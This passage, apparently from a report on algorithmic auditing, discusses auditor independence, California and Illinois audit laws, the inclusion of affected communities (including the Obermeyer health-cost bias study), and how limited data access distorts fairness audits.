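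An auditor can favor the organization being audited without falsifying anything, by choosing the more flattering of two reasonable methods or describing a serious fault as an opportunity for improvement.

Raji and colleagues collect evidence on this problem from other industries, where it has been studied for decades. Car owners who can choose where to have their emissions tested are less likely to return to a station that fails them, and they move towards lenient inspectors. Stations with more chances to sell the customer something else are more likely to pass cars that don't meet the standard. Researchers have found similar patterns in credit ratings, accounting and factory inspections. The best-known failure is Arthur Andersen's auditing of the energy company Enron, which also paid it consulting fees and was a client it feared losing.

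Raji and colleagues conclude that an audit can be independent in name only. If the audited company picks and pays the auditor, sets the questions, controls access and doesn't have to act on the result, the audit may in practice be no different from the company checking its own work. That seems right, though a company rarely controls all of these things completely. An audit from 2021 is a good case for examining them one by one.

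### The pymetrics audit

pymetrics was a company that had job applicants play computer games and used the results to recommend candidates to employers. It paid for an audit by Christo Wilson, Alan Mislove and colleagues at Northeastern University, published in 2021. The auditors could examine the company's source code. They also ran the software on deliberately biased data, which is a good way of finding out whether its safeguards work.

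The auditors mainly examined whether pymetrics checked its models against the four-fifths rule before employers used them, as it said it did, and concluded that it did. They did not examine whether the games identified good workers. An applicant rejected by a model that passed the four-fifths rule could still have lost the job because of a game that had nothing to do with the work. Code and test data also can't show how a particular employer used the recommendations. A separate 2026 study of pymetrics data is discussed later, under outcome testing.

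Publication was the strongest safeguard. The auditors presented their method and results at a peer-reviewed conference on fairness in computing, where other researchers could criticise both. This is much better than keeping the report under a non-disclosure agreement.

The other safeguards were weaker. The auditors called it a "cooperative audit", and pymetrics helped to frame the questions. Raji and colleagues also note that the contract restricted some of what the auditors could share. In an open letter, members of the conference community objected to the company marketing the work as a peer-reviewed "third-party audit" when it had funded the study and several of its employees had co-authored the paper.

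None of this makes the audit's findings false, and readers can fairly rely on them for the narrow claim about the software's checks, especially since the method is public. But an employer that read "independently audited" in a brochure might easily have assumed that someone had examined whether the games were a sensible way to hire people.

### Four ways to reduce the conflict

The simplest remedy is to stop auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit. In the example above, this would cut the cost of a bad report from $400,000 to $80,000. The evidence mostly supports such bans. One study that Raji and colleagues cite found that the chance to sell other services could lower the quality of routine financial audits but had no effect on the quality of expert reports for companies facing a takeover.

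Rotation means replacing the auditor after a set period. An analysis of nearly 17,000 factory audits found that inspectors were more lenient at sites they had visited before. However, a new auditor has to learn the system from scratch, and the evidence on forced rotation is mixed. US law requires public companies to change the lead partner on their financial audit regularly. One study of these changes found few benefits overall, but more corrections to past accounts in the first two years after a change, which suggests that new partners notice errors. For a decision system, three years would be a reasonable compromise. The auditor would spend most of the first year learning where the data comes from and would have two more years to use that knowledge.

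A third option is for a regulator to assign the auditor. The employer would still have an audit every year but could no longer shop around for a lenient auditor. A fourth option is pooled funding, in which all the audited companies pay into a fund that pays the auditors. The two work best together, because an employer that negotiates the fee keeps some influence over an assigned auditor, and auditors paid from a fund still have a reason to please employers if employers choose them.

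The best evidence for these two remedies is a two-year randomised trial of pollution audits that Duflo and colleagues ran in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors were more accurate under a new system that assigned them at random, rechecked some of their readings, and paid them from a common pool rather than letting the factories pay them. Because the trial tested these changes together, the improvement can't be attributed to pooled payment alone.

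The idea has some support in the AI industry. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that governments fund independent evaluators directly or arrange pooled funding for them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a California bill, quotes the proposal. The proposal concerns evaluators of the most advanced models, but the method isn't specific to them. A city could charge every employer that uses a hiring tool a small fee, draw auditors from an approved list, and recheck one audit in ten.

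A pooled fund doesn't guarantee independent audits. If the largest vendors controlled the fund, they could withhold money from an auditor they all disliked. Assignment by a regulator depends on the regulator doing its job, which can't be assumed in New York.

An employer doesn't have to wait for a regulator. Its board can choose the audit firm instead of leaving the choice to the department that bought the system. The board can offer a non-renewable three-year contract with a fixed fee that doesn't depend on the findings. Since the firm has no renewal to lose, the $80,000 penalty for an unfavorable report mostly disappears. The contract should also let the firm publish a summary in its own words, including a list of anything it asked for and didn't get.

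### Who works in the field

Costanza-Chock and colleagues made the first broad attempt to count the people who do this work. They searched for anyone involved in auditing AI systems or in closely related work and found 438 people at 189 organisations. They interviewed ten leading figures and surveyed contacts at all the organisations, receiving 152 responses. Only 56 respondents had personally taken part in an audit, and most of the rest were researchers or advocates. Ninety respondents were in the United States. These figures are from 2022, and the field has certainly grown since then.

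The survey found little agreement on how to audit. Only 7% of auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools, and one internal audit lead at a social media company told interviewers there were "literally no standards". Over three quarters of auditors checked accuracy and fairness statistics, but only about half checked whether people had a working way to report harm or appeal a decision.

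Outsiders also had trouble judging the auditors' work. Most respondents (82%) wanted the law to require at least some disclosure of audit results. But when the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their process, only seven supplied any documentation and four linked to results. Several blamed confidentiality agreements with clients. Cathy O'Neil, who runs ORCAA, said that clients wouldn't hire her if she insisted on disclosure. Only a law that applied to every firm would remove that problem.

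Some credentials now exist. In 2025 ISACA, a professional association for people who audit computer systems, launched a certificate in AI auditing for people who already hold an audit qualification. There is also an International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, whose founding members include the head of the audit firm BABL AI. The international standard ISO/IEC 42006, also from 2025, sets requirements for firms that certify how organisations manage AI. A certificate from one of these firms can show that an employer has a procedure for handling complaints about its résumé scorer, but not that the scorer treats men and women alike.

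Raji and colleagues found good evidence for training auditors. In one study, food inspectors who looked at the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, and a randomised trial showed that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. The evidence for licences is weaker, since several studies found that stricter or looser licensing rules for accountants made no real difference to quality. Inspecting the auditors' own work seems to help. After a US oversight board began inspecting the firms that audit public companies, some of the weaker ones left the market.

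### California's register and Illinois's audits

On September 9, 2026, California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors. SB 813 sets criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that can assess AI systems. AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws and that the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed them as a state-specific scheme ahead of national and international standards.

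The second law in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires a state agency to open the register by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. A covered audit is one that checks the internal controls, processes or systems an organisation needs to comply with state law. That definition probably excludes New York bias audits and audits of a benefits agency's own promise about its error rate.

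The law has some useful rules on independence. Auditors may not check their own work or assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the client in a job with real responsibility for the subject of the audit. They also may not conduct an audit if they have a financial or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement. Reasonable payment for the audit doesn't count as such an interest, so the client can still choose and pay the auditor. The law doesn't require rotation. Accountants who follow their own profession's rules are exempt from these requirements.

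Legislators weakened at least one rule during drafting. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for a year after the audit. The final version bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit.

Registration also does little to test an auditor's competence. Auditors must list their certifications, the standards they use and the basis for any claims they make about their methods. The law requires them to assign competent people, but it doesn't require the agency to check anyone's competence before registering an auditor. The agency must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor after giving it a chance to respond. A registered auditor must give the client a report that lists any material gaps in access or evidence, but the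 law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

The register could be expensive. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees from 200 registered firms covered all of that, each firm would pay $25,000 to $50,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but a non-profit group might have to stop auditing.

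Neither law requires an audit. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in July 2026 that California had repeatedly considered requiring AI audits but had never done so. AB 1018, one of the bills then pending, would have required independent audits of systems used for consequential decisions about people.

An Illinois law signed on July 6, 2026, requires yearly independent audits of developers that build the most advanced AI models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following the developer's own published plan for managing catastrophic risks. The state attorney general can read the full report, and the developer must publish a summary. The law doesn't require an audit of a hospital's sepsis model or an employer's résumé scorer, even if it runs on a covered developer's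 model.

### Whether there are enough auditors

Critics say these laws rely on a profession that barely exists. Bramwell (2026) makes this complaint about Illinois in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* California's Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups made the same complaint about AB 1405, calling the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". The trade groups represent companies that might have to pay for audits, but they could still be right.

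How far they are right depends on what the audit involves. Suppose 5,000 employers each need one audit a year, and an auditor works 45 weeks a year. If a thorough audit takes one person 12 weeks, the country needs about 1,330 full-time auditors. That is three times as many people as Costanza-Chock and colleagues found in 2022, and most of those weren't auditors. But if the audit only requires calculating impact ratios from clean records, one week may be enough, and about 110 people could do all the audits. Many statisticians could learn the work quickly.

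Even experienced auditors lack agreed methods for the harder questions. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very hard to build tests that reliably measure what the assessor wants to know. Illinois has avoided part of this problem by having auditors check whether a developer followed the law and its own plan. Auditors in other fields routinely make that kind of check, but judging whether the plan was any good would take much rarer knowledge.

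The auditing profession would probably take a long time to mature if audits weren't required, because few people will train for work that nobody has to buy. Auditors in the 2022 survey named companies' unwillingness to be audited and the cost as their two biggest obstacles. But a sudden legal requirement could lead companies to hire the cheapest firm that will approve their systems. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the audit firm Parity, worried about a rush of "disingenuous businesses" if the law required audits without defining them.

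The sensible course is to begin with narrow questions that existing auditors can answer, recheck a sample of their work, and add harder questions as methods improve. California's register does little of this so far. Until something better exists, an employer choosing a firm should ask to see an audit it has published. When the survey's respondents named the best auditors in the field, everyone mentioned more than once had published at least one audit.

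## Combining technical skill with knowledge of the people affected

An independent audit firm that is good at statistics can still miss a serious fault because nobody on its team knows how the decisions affect people. A claimant who has dealt with a benefits system for years may know exactly what is wrong with it but have no way of showing how often it goes wrong.

### Five kinds of knowledge

An audit draws on at least five kinds of knowledge. One person may have several of them, but each can help auditors find faults they would probably miss without it.

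- Statistics and machine learning: A fraud model might do very well in its vendor's tests because the test data include a field that investigators fill in only after they open a case. That field is empty for new claims, so the model does much worse in use. A machine-learning specialist would check for this kind of leak.
- The field of use: *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* cites a stroke model that relied on colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury. A statistician would see three useful predictors. A doctor would see three signs that someone uses a lot of health care, and would worry that the model works worse for people who don't.
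- Law: An agency's formula for cutting benefits might be accurate, while its letters explain the cuts too vaguely for anyone to appeal. A lawyer would read the letters. Birhane and colleagues mention a case in Idaho in which the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, won an injunction against benefit cuts that an algorithm had calculated for people with developmental disabilities.
- Audit practice: An agency might offer the auditor 200 closed files that its managers have already pulled. An experienced auditor would draw a fresh sample from the full log, and might find that one flagged claim in ten has no file at all.
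- The lives and culture of those affected: In some communities, friends and relatives run savings clubs. Everyone pays in each month, and members take turns receiving the whole pot. A fraud system might treat a $3,000 payout as undeclared income. Anyone who has belonged to a savings club would recognise the deposit, but a statistician might see only an unusual number.

### A health system that predicted the wrong thing

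*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial system that chose US patients for a program of extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored about 200 million people a year. The researchers had records for 43,539 white patients and 6,079 Black patients at one large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% for the program, and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%.

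The system predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year. It would have passed two obvious checks, because it did not use race as an input and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. The Society of Actuaries had already evaluated ten widely used systems, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

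Cost is a poor stand-in for need. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year to treat than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients averaged 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia.

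The researchers ran a simulation to estimate the effect on selection. They compared a white patient just above the cut-off with a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient was sicker. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the cut-off were equally healthy. The Black share of the automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models to test how changing what the system predicts would affect the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. That share was 14.1% when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. The 46.5% comes from a separate analysis, but people sometimes misread it as the result of changing what the system predicts. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*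 (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026), for example, describes it as what would have happened if the vendor had replaced cost with a closer measure of need.

Chronic conditions were the better target, but the top 3% of patients in that model accounted for only 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% in the total-cost model. A statistician can measure this trade-off, but choosing between the targets requires a view about what the programme is for.

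The researchers found the fault because they knew that equally sick people don't receive equal care. Poverty makes it harder to get to appointments, even for people with insurance, and Black patients have long had less trust in the health system. In one trial the researchers cite, Black patients took up more preventive care when they were randomly assigned a Black doctor. Knowing this, the researchers had reason to compare the scores with diagnoses and blood tests as well as with bills.

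The four researchers also had strong technical skills. They worked in public health, medicine, health policy and a business school, and they could build predictive models and run simulations. Someone who knew only that Black patients received less care might have suspected a problem but couldn't have measured it. The measurements led the vendor to repeat the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country, and it found the same bias. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the findings came from a single hospital and may not apply elsewhere, but the vendor's check largely answers that concern. When the vendor and the researchers tried a prediction target that combined health and cost, the measured bias fell by 84%.

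The study relied on records, not interviews with patients, so it is better evidence for including people who know the field than for including the people affected. Ragnedda and Ruiu go further and argue that affected communities should have a say in a system's objective before anyone uses it. Although the study can't show this, giving patients a say might have exposed the problem years earlier, since many could have explained that a low medical bill doesn't mean good health.

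### Evidence of a gap

The review by Birhane and colleagues is the broadest evidence that academic auditors favour quantitative methods. These methods dominated in the computing conferences they searched, and few audits involved the people affected. The main exceptions were audits that examined the whole setting around a system, such as one that held workshops with child-welfare workers and families. Even among these, only 6 of 15 abstracts mentioned interviews, workshops or other qualitative methods.

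The review may overstate the gap. Computing conferences attract people who prefer quantitative methods, and the search left out general journals such as *Science*, where Obermeyer and colleagues published. Journalists and campaign groups used interviews and documents much more. Birhane and colleagues add, however, that some campaign groups lack the skills for complex statistics.

Technology companies have trouble finding the right people even when they want to. For *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 practitioners from nine companies who had all asked users to help test their AI products. Eight had used standard fairness software and found that it gave them averages but didn't show why something offended or harmed people.

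All 12 said their methods for recruiting the people they needed were inadequate, and six relied heavily on personal networks or previous users. One company in the United States needed people from Japan and Korea to judge whether its labels for the sea between the two countries might cause offence, but it had few Asian employees and struggled to find anyone. Another team invented fictional users and imagined their reactions, but gave up when it realised that white staff were still guessing what Black artists would think.

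These practitioners had already tried to involve users and had agreed to talk about it. Companies that have never tried are probably further behind.

Readers of an audit often can't tell whether the auditors had the right knowledge. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, checked 20 evaluation reports on leading AI models. Twelve included some information about the evaluators' expertise, but only three described the evaluators' background, such as their track record or their relationship to the subject. These reports cover general-purpose models, not hiring or benefits systems, but an audit of any system should include this information.

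### Interviews and fieldwork

Interviews can show an auditor what to look for in the data. In a benefits audit, the auditor would first use the agency's records to choose interviewees with different experiences. They would include people whom the system flagged but investigators cleared, people who lost their benefits, people who were never flagged, and people who gave up halfway through a claim.

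Next, the auditor would ask each person to describe what happened, from the application to the last letter, without suggesting what might have gone wrong. The auditor would also watch caseworkers at work, because they may describe the official procedure in an interview but do something else when they are busy.

The team would then use the data to test each account. If three people mention savings clubs, the statistician can search the log for claims with one large deposit and count how many turned out to be proper. Finally, the auditor would take the results back to the people interviewed, who may notice something the team has misunderstood.

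One practitioner interviewed by Deng and colleagues worked on a model that predicted who would donate to an institution. When the team talked to donors from minority backgrounds, it realised that its database was "full of rich white people". The team then changed how it defined the problem and its plans for the model. Testing the model's accuracy on that database would probably not have prompted these changes.

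Fieldwork is slow. Twenty one-hour interviews could easily take two weeks, including finding people and writing up the notes. Some managers also dismiss the stories that fieldwork produces, but five of the 12 practitioners said they collected users' own words partly because quotations persuaded colleagues to act when charts had not.

### Audits led by users

In a user-led audit, the people who use a system or are subject to it decide what to test. Some of these audits begin without help from researchers. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) lists several examples. Twitter users found racial bias in how the site cropped photographs, and small business owners investigated whether the review site Yelp treated them worse if they didn't buy advertising. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) says that user complaints often surprise product teams that thought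 they had checked their systems thoroughly.

Researchers have since tried to make the process more systematic. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WeAudit*, built a website for testing programs that generate images from written descriptions. It divides the work into six activities:

1. Explore: the user tries different descriptions and compares the images side by side.
2. Inspect: the user looks more closely at a possible pattern.
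3. Reflect: the user considers who might be harmed, and draws on personal experience.
4. Report: the user describes the problem in a standard form.
5. Discuss: other users respond to the report.
6. Verify: other users check whether the problem is real.

The researchers designed the site after watching 11 people, aged 18 to 80, test an image generator. One asked for "An African man and his car", suspected a bias in the objects that appeared, and tried again with the man in the United States and then in Africa, much as a trained auditor would. But most of the 11 didn't draw on their own lives until the researchers told them to, so people invited for their relevant experience also need to be asked to use it.

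*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), an overview, concludes that ordinary users find failures that experts overlook, especially those that appear only in particular situations. *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (2025) points out that researchers have largely neglected young people as auditors, although teenagers in one study identified harmful biases in AI systems that their classmates had built.

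Most of this work covers image generators, chatbots and social media, which anyone can try. A rejected job applicant can't usually put ten versions of a résumé through an employer's scorer. To test a decision system this way, the people affected would need a test copy from the employer or vendor, or they would have to pool their own results. *MonitrLLM* (2026) offers one possible way to pool them. It records a community's everyday use of language models, what people were trying to do and whether they thought it worked. Benefits claimants could do something similar with their decision letters, although only people who knew about the project and trusted it would send them.

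### Panels of affected people

A panel lets affected people compare experiences and question each other. *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes a 90-minute workshop in which 16 queer people with backgrounds in AI examined four types of system, including a mental health chatbot for queer youth and software that removes sexual images from social media.

The organisers first explained a way of sorting harms that other researchers had developed for children's use of the internet. Its four categories are what a system shows people (content), what behaviour it encourages (conduct), whom it connects or separates (contact), and the terms on which people use it (contract). Groups of four then had 30 minutes to look for each kind of harm at every stage, from defining the problem to evaluating the finished system. They had prompts such as "Whose data is included?" Each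 group then spent ten minutes choosing its main findings, before everyone discussed what the four cases had in common.

All four groups traced harms to how the developers had defined the problem and collected the data. The group that examined image removal, for example, wanted to know who had decided what counted as "sexually explicit". Obermeyer and colleagues had found a fault at the same stage using a completely different method. The participants also noticed benefits. The group discussing the chatbot accepted that it might do more good than harm for someone who couldn't safely see a therapist.

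This trial was useful but limited. The groups had only half an hour and discussed types of system without testing a real product. The shared worksheet may also have steered them towards similar answers, as Pranav and colleagues acknowledge.

A panel for an actual benefits system could do more. It might meet three times during an audit, first to list the harms members want the team to test, then to question the early results, and finally to comment on the draft findings. The auditor would have to respond in writing on every harm listed and give a reason for any it didn't test. Members who had seen the whole process could return for the next audit, with a few new people each time so that the panel doesn't become too familiar with the agency.

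### Testing in local languages and regions

A system that works well in English for people in a capital city may work badly elsewhere. One practitioner interviewed by Deng and colleagues recruited native speakers to check language software because nobody on the development team spoke the language or knew its idioms. Another worked with images from all over the world, many containing signs with local meanings, and said the team could never cover them all.

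For a benefits system that reads written statements, the auditor could start with 100 realistic claims in English. Native speakers of another language would rewrite each claim as a local claimant might, keeping the facts but using their own idioms, name order and style of address. They wouldn't use machine translation, because it might remove the differences the test is meant to find. The team would then run both versions through a test copy of the system and compare the results for each pair.

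Suppose the system flags six claims in both languages, two only in English and 14 only in Spanish. If language made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about once in 240 tests. The native speakers would then read the 14 claims and look for the cause. They might find that the system treats two surnames as evidence of two identities. The team should repeat the exercise by region, because Spanish speakers in Miami and rural Texas may describe their work and families differently.

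The evidence for this kind of testing comes mostly from practitioners' accounts rather than measured comparisons. Suitable tools are also scarce. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study in which teachers in Hawai'i helped design auditing tools, notes that most earlier work focused more on helping individual users than on the needs of particular communities.

### What non-specialists find

*End-User Audits* (2022), by Michelle Lam and colleagues at Stanford and the University of Pennsylvania, is the best direct comparison between non-specialists and experts. The team chose Perspective API, a widely used tool that scores how toxic a text is, because experts had already audited it.

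Lam's team recruited 17 people without technical backgrounds and gave them a program called IndieLabel. Each person rated about 20 comments on a five-point scale. IndieLabel then predicted how that person would rate a much larger collection and showed where the predicted ratings differed from Perspective's. According to Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), an audit covering several topics took about half an hour.

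The 17 participants found the same kinds of problems that experts had found, along with others that had received little attention. Perspective missed some veiled forms of hate and wrongly flagged slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. This is encouraging, but the experts had done their audits earlier with different methods, so the study can't show how many faults each group would have missed under the same conditions. IndieLabel also did most of the statistical work, so the study tested lay knowledge combined with technical help.

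Obermeyer and colleagues instead compared doctors to a model with a better target. The doctors, though not lay people, had local knowledge that the system lacked and could consult records before deciding whom to enrol. The table compares the actual results with those of two simulated ways of choosing patients.

| How patients were chosen | Black share of those enrolled |
|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions and the hospital's other rules | 19.2% |
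| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% |
| The most predicted chronic conditions among patients with similar scores | 26.9% |

The doctors did barely better than random choice, and by the study's test the difference could easily be due to chance. Administrative rules also affected who enrolled, so the doctors weren't entirely responsible for the result. Still, their knowledge of individual patients did little to correct the bias.

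Other studies provide weaker evidence. In the main test of WeAudit, 45 people spent three weeks auditing an image generator. Ten AI industry practitioners then reviewed the results and found them useful, but no group of experts did the same audit for comparison. Pranav and colleagues say their workshop can't show that community audits find harms that technical audits miss, because they didn't run a technical audit of the same systems. Overall, the evidence supports adding affected people to a technical team but gives little reason to think they could replace one.

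### Objections to involving affected people

Having participants who represent only themselves would be a serious flaw in a survey, but it matters less when the aim is to discover faults. One claimant's story about a savings club is enough to start a search of the log, even if nobody else on the panel has heard of such a thing. Unrepresentative participants are still a common objection, and it applies to the workshop run by Pranav and colleagues, which recruited all 16 people at one conference and didn't record their other demographic characteristics.

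Small panels will still miss many faults. If a fault affects one claimant in 20, a panel of 16 claimants chosen at random has a 56% chance of including someone affected, and a panel of 60 has a 95% chance. If the fault affects only one claimant in 100, the chance for the panel of 16 drops to 15%. An auditor with a small panel should therefore recruit people from groups that are likely to have problems, and leave the statistician to work out how common each problem is.

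Critics also worry that organisations will use people's time without paying them or listening to them. All 12 practitioners in the company interviews said they paid participants, but some didn't know how to pay for open-ended discussion. One team considered paying for "quality feedback" but dropped the idea because it couldn't define quality. The simplest answer is to pay people by the hour, regardless of what they find.

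Getting an organisation to listen is harder. Eight of the 12 practitioners said companies would prioritise some users' complaints over others, which one called "yelling power". When another presented a complex account of users' problems and couldn't supply a percentage, a manager called the account "distracting and counterproductive". Six worried about bad publicity, and one would have liked the users' reports to go only to the company.

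Ragnedda and Ruiu note that the EU's AI Act requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on people's rights, but only encourages them to involve affected groups "where appropriate". An audit contract can go further by giving the panel the right to publish its own comments alongside the report.

Lived experience can't replace measurement. A rejected applicant doesn't know how the employer treated other people with the same qualifications, and no patient could have discovered the bias in the health system from a single medical file. People can also be wrong about why they were treated badly, and blame software for a caseworker's decision. An auditor should test such claims before publishing them as findings, and should also test technical claims, including the claim that a system is fair because it predicts cost equally well for everyone.

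Finally, people within a community disagree. Lam's participants were divided over a slur for people with intellectual disabilities. Some objected only when someone used it as an insult, while others thought it had no place in their community. A majority vote would hide this disagreement and could also hide the most useful report. One practitioner interviewed by Deng and colleagues imagined everyone approving a sentence except "auditor number 39", who noticed a harm that nobody else was in a position to see.

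It helps to separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about what is acceptable. If panel members disagree about whether the agency's letters arrive late, the auditor can check the dates. If they disagree about how much delay is reasonable, the report should give each view, the reasons for it, and roughly who holds it.

### A sample team for a benefits-fraud system

Suppose a benefits agency wants a full audit of its fraud system. The team will need someone whom immigrant claimants are willing to talk to. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, cite the example of Rotterdam, where a system for detecting welfare fraud was biased against immigrants. A reasonable team might look like this:

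| Member | Main work | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Lead auditor | Plans the audit, draws the samples, checks the evidence and writes the report | 18 |
| Statistician with machine-learning experience | Measures error rates and looks for faults in the data and model | 16 |
| Community researcher who speaks the claimants' main languages | Conducts interviews, runs the panel and organises language tests | 15 |
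| Former caseworker from another agency | Explains how claims work and what each data field means in practice | 6 |
| Welfare lawyer | Checks the use of personal data, the decision letters and the appeals process | 5 |

This comes to 60 working days, or 12 weeks for one person. The team would also have a panel of 12 claimants, including some whom the system wrongly flagged. Three meetings of three hours each would take 108 hours of their time in total. Deng and colleagues paid the company practitioners $35 an hour to be interviewed. At the same rate, the panel would cost $3,780, a small part of the cost of the audit.

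An agency that can't afford all this could combine roles. For example, a statistician who used to work in benefits might replace the caseworker. Dropping the community researcher and the panel to save money would be a mistake, because the remaining members would probably all look for faults in the same places.

When members disagree, the lead auditor should decide whether the evidence is strong enough to support a finding, after asking the statistician to test any factual dispute that the data can resolve. The lawyer should have the final word within the team on how the report describes the law. Members shouldn't settle disagreements by voting, but any member, as well as the panel, should be able to add a signed dissent.

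Some disagreements are not for the team to settle. Suppose the panel mentions that savings clubs can explain large deposits, and the statistician goes back to the 400 closed claims that the system had flagged, of which 120 were improper. The system flagged 60 of the 400 mainly because of a single large deposit, and only six of those 60 were improper. Without the deposit rule, the agency would have investigated 340 claims and found 114 improper ones, raising the share of correct flags from 30% to 34%. Dropping the rule would have spared 54 people a needless investigation but missed six improper claims.

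The former caseworker might want to keep the rule because of the money lost on those six claims. The panel might want to scrap it because an investigation can leave a family without rent money for weeks. They agree on the figures but disagree about what matters more. The lead auditor should report the figures and both arguments, and the agency's director should decide and publish the reasons, because the director is answerable for both the money and the delays. If the lawyer concludes that the rule unlawfully discriminates by national origin, the director should suspend it, however much money it saves.

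## Getting access to the system and its data

The benefits team described above could do little if the agency refused to hand over its claim records. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 people who audit AI systems or build tools for auditors. Access to data was among the problems the interviewees mentioned most often. One complained that companies usually let in only people "willing to say nice things" about the technology.

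### Five levels of access

Published totals are the least an auditor can work with. An agency might report that it flagged 300 of 5,000 claims from men and 450 of 5,000 from women. The auditor can then compare how often the agency flags each group and, if it also reports how many flags were right, some error rates. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes a 2021 case in which the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only such totals for a system that looked for childcare benefit fraud. The institute's analysis still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government. But an auditor can't use totals to study anything the agency didn't tabulate, such as how the system treats women over 60. Totals also don't explain why results differ between groups, and the auditor has to trust that the agency counted correctly.

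An auditor with query access can submit invented cases and see the system's outputs. This is the best way to test whether a single detail affects the output, as Facchini did with the names of startup founders. It doesn't show what happened to real applicants, who may be very different from the invented ones, or what staff did with the scores.

Individual records have one row per person, with the information the system received, its output, the final decision and ideally what happened afterwards. An auditor can use them to compare error rates, look at smaller groups and recount the results at a different cut-off. ProPublica got its COMPAS records through a public records request. The researchers Koulish and Evans needed court orders to get records from a risk tool used by US immigration enforcement. An auditor who has only the records can't tell how the system would score someone unlike anybody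 in the file, and often can't tell which of several related facts lowered a score.

An auditor who has a copy of the model can rerun old cases, remove an input to see what changes, or test a proposed fix. The auditor must first confirm that the copy is the version in use. Even an exact copy doesn't show how people use the output, such as whether recruiters read past the first ten names on the list.

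Auditors can learn from documents and staff why the system works as it does, who chose the cut-off, which alternatives the organisation rejected and which complaints it dismissed. They still need to check these accounts against the records.

Researchers call access to inputs and outputs alone "black-box" and full access to the model "white-box". According to Vadlamani and colleagues, outside researchers usually have black-box access, internal teams have white-box access, and hired auditors and regulators have something in between. More access isn't always better. A journalist told Ojewale and colleagues that inside access "can actually be a trap" because it gives such a limited view, and preferred to study outputs because those are what affect people. That is sensible for a journalist, but outputs rarely reveal the cause of a fault. For most hiring, lending and benefits systems, it is most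 useful for the auditor to ask for individual records first, then documents and interviews, and then the model if the results need explaining.

### How reduced data distorts an audit

To protect people's privacy, organisations often remove or disguise part of their data before sharing it. Zaccour and colleagues measured how much this can distort a simple comparison between racial groups.

The researchers built two models from public US data. One predicted whether people released on parole in Georgia would reoffend within three years, using records of 25,835 people. The other predicted whether low-income people in New York State had public health insurance, using records of 221,702. They trained each model on 70% of the records, kept 30% for the audit, and repeated this with 100 random splits. They also made a second version of each case with a very large racial gap by reassigning 95% of the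 people with a positive prediction to the disadvantaged group.

For the parole model, the researchers measured the difference between the shares of Black and white people it predicted would reoffend. For the insurance model, they averaged two differences between the groups, one in how often it correctly predicted coverage and the other in how often it predicted coverage that people didn't have. They calculated a 95% range for each measure from the complete audit data, then degraded the data and counted how many of the new estimates still fell within that range.

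Researchers have compared three levels of access. In the first, the auditor had only the totals of right and wrong predictions for each group. In the second, the auditor had individual records along with the model's predictions, or could query the model to get them. In the third, the auditor had individual records without predictions, but knew the model's type and settings and had to train a copy. In 2023, the French campaign group La Quadrature du Net similarly rebuilt a family benefits agency's fraud model and tested it on invented claimants.

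Totals did surprisingly well, even after the researchers added random noise to them. This technique, called differential privacy, makes it hard to tell whether any particular person is in the data. With the full samples and moderate noise, every estimate stayed within the range. With only 1,000 people, many estimates fell outside it, but moderate noise was still very unlikely to lead an auditor to the wrong conclusion.

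Individual records were more fragile. The table shows the average share of estimates that stayed within the range.

| Change to the records | With the model's predictions | Without predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of people removed | 68% | 68% |
| 1% of values missing, only in the disadvantaged group | 72% | 25% |
| Artificial people in place of real ones | 7% at most | 8% at most |

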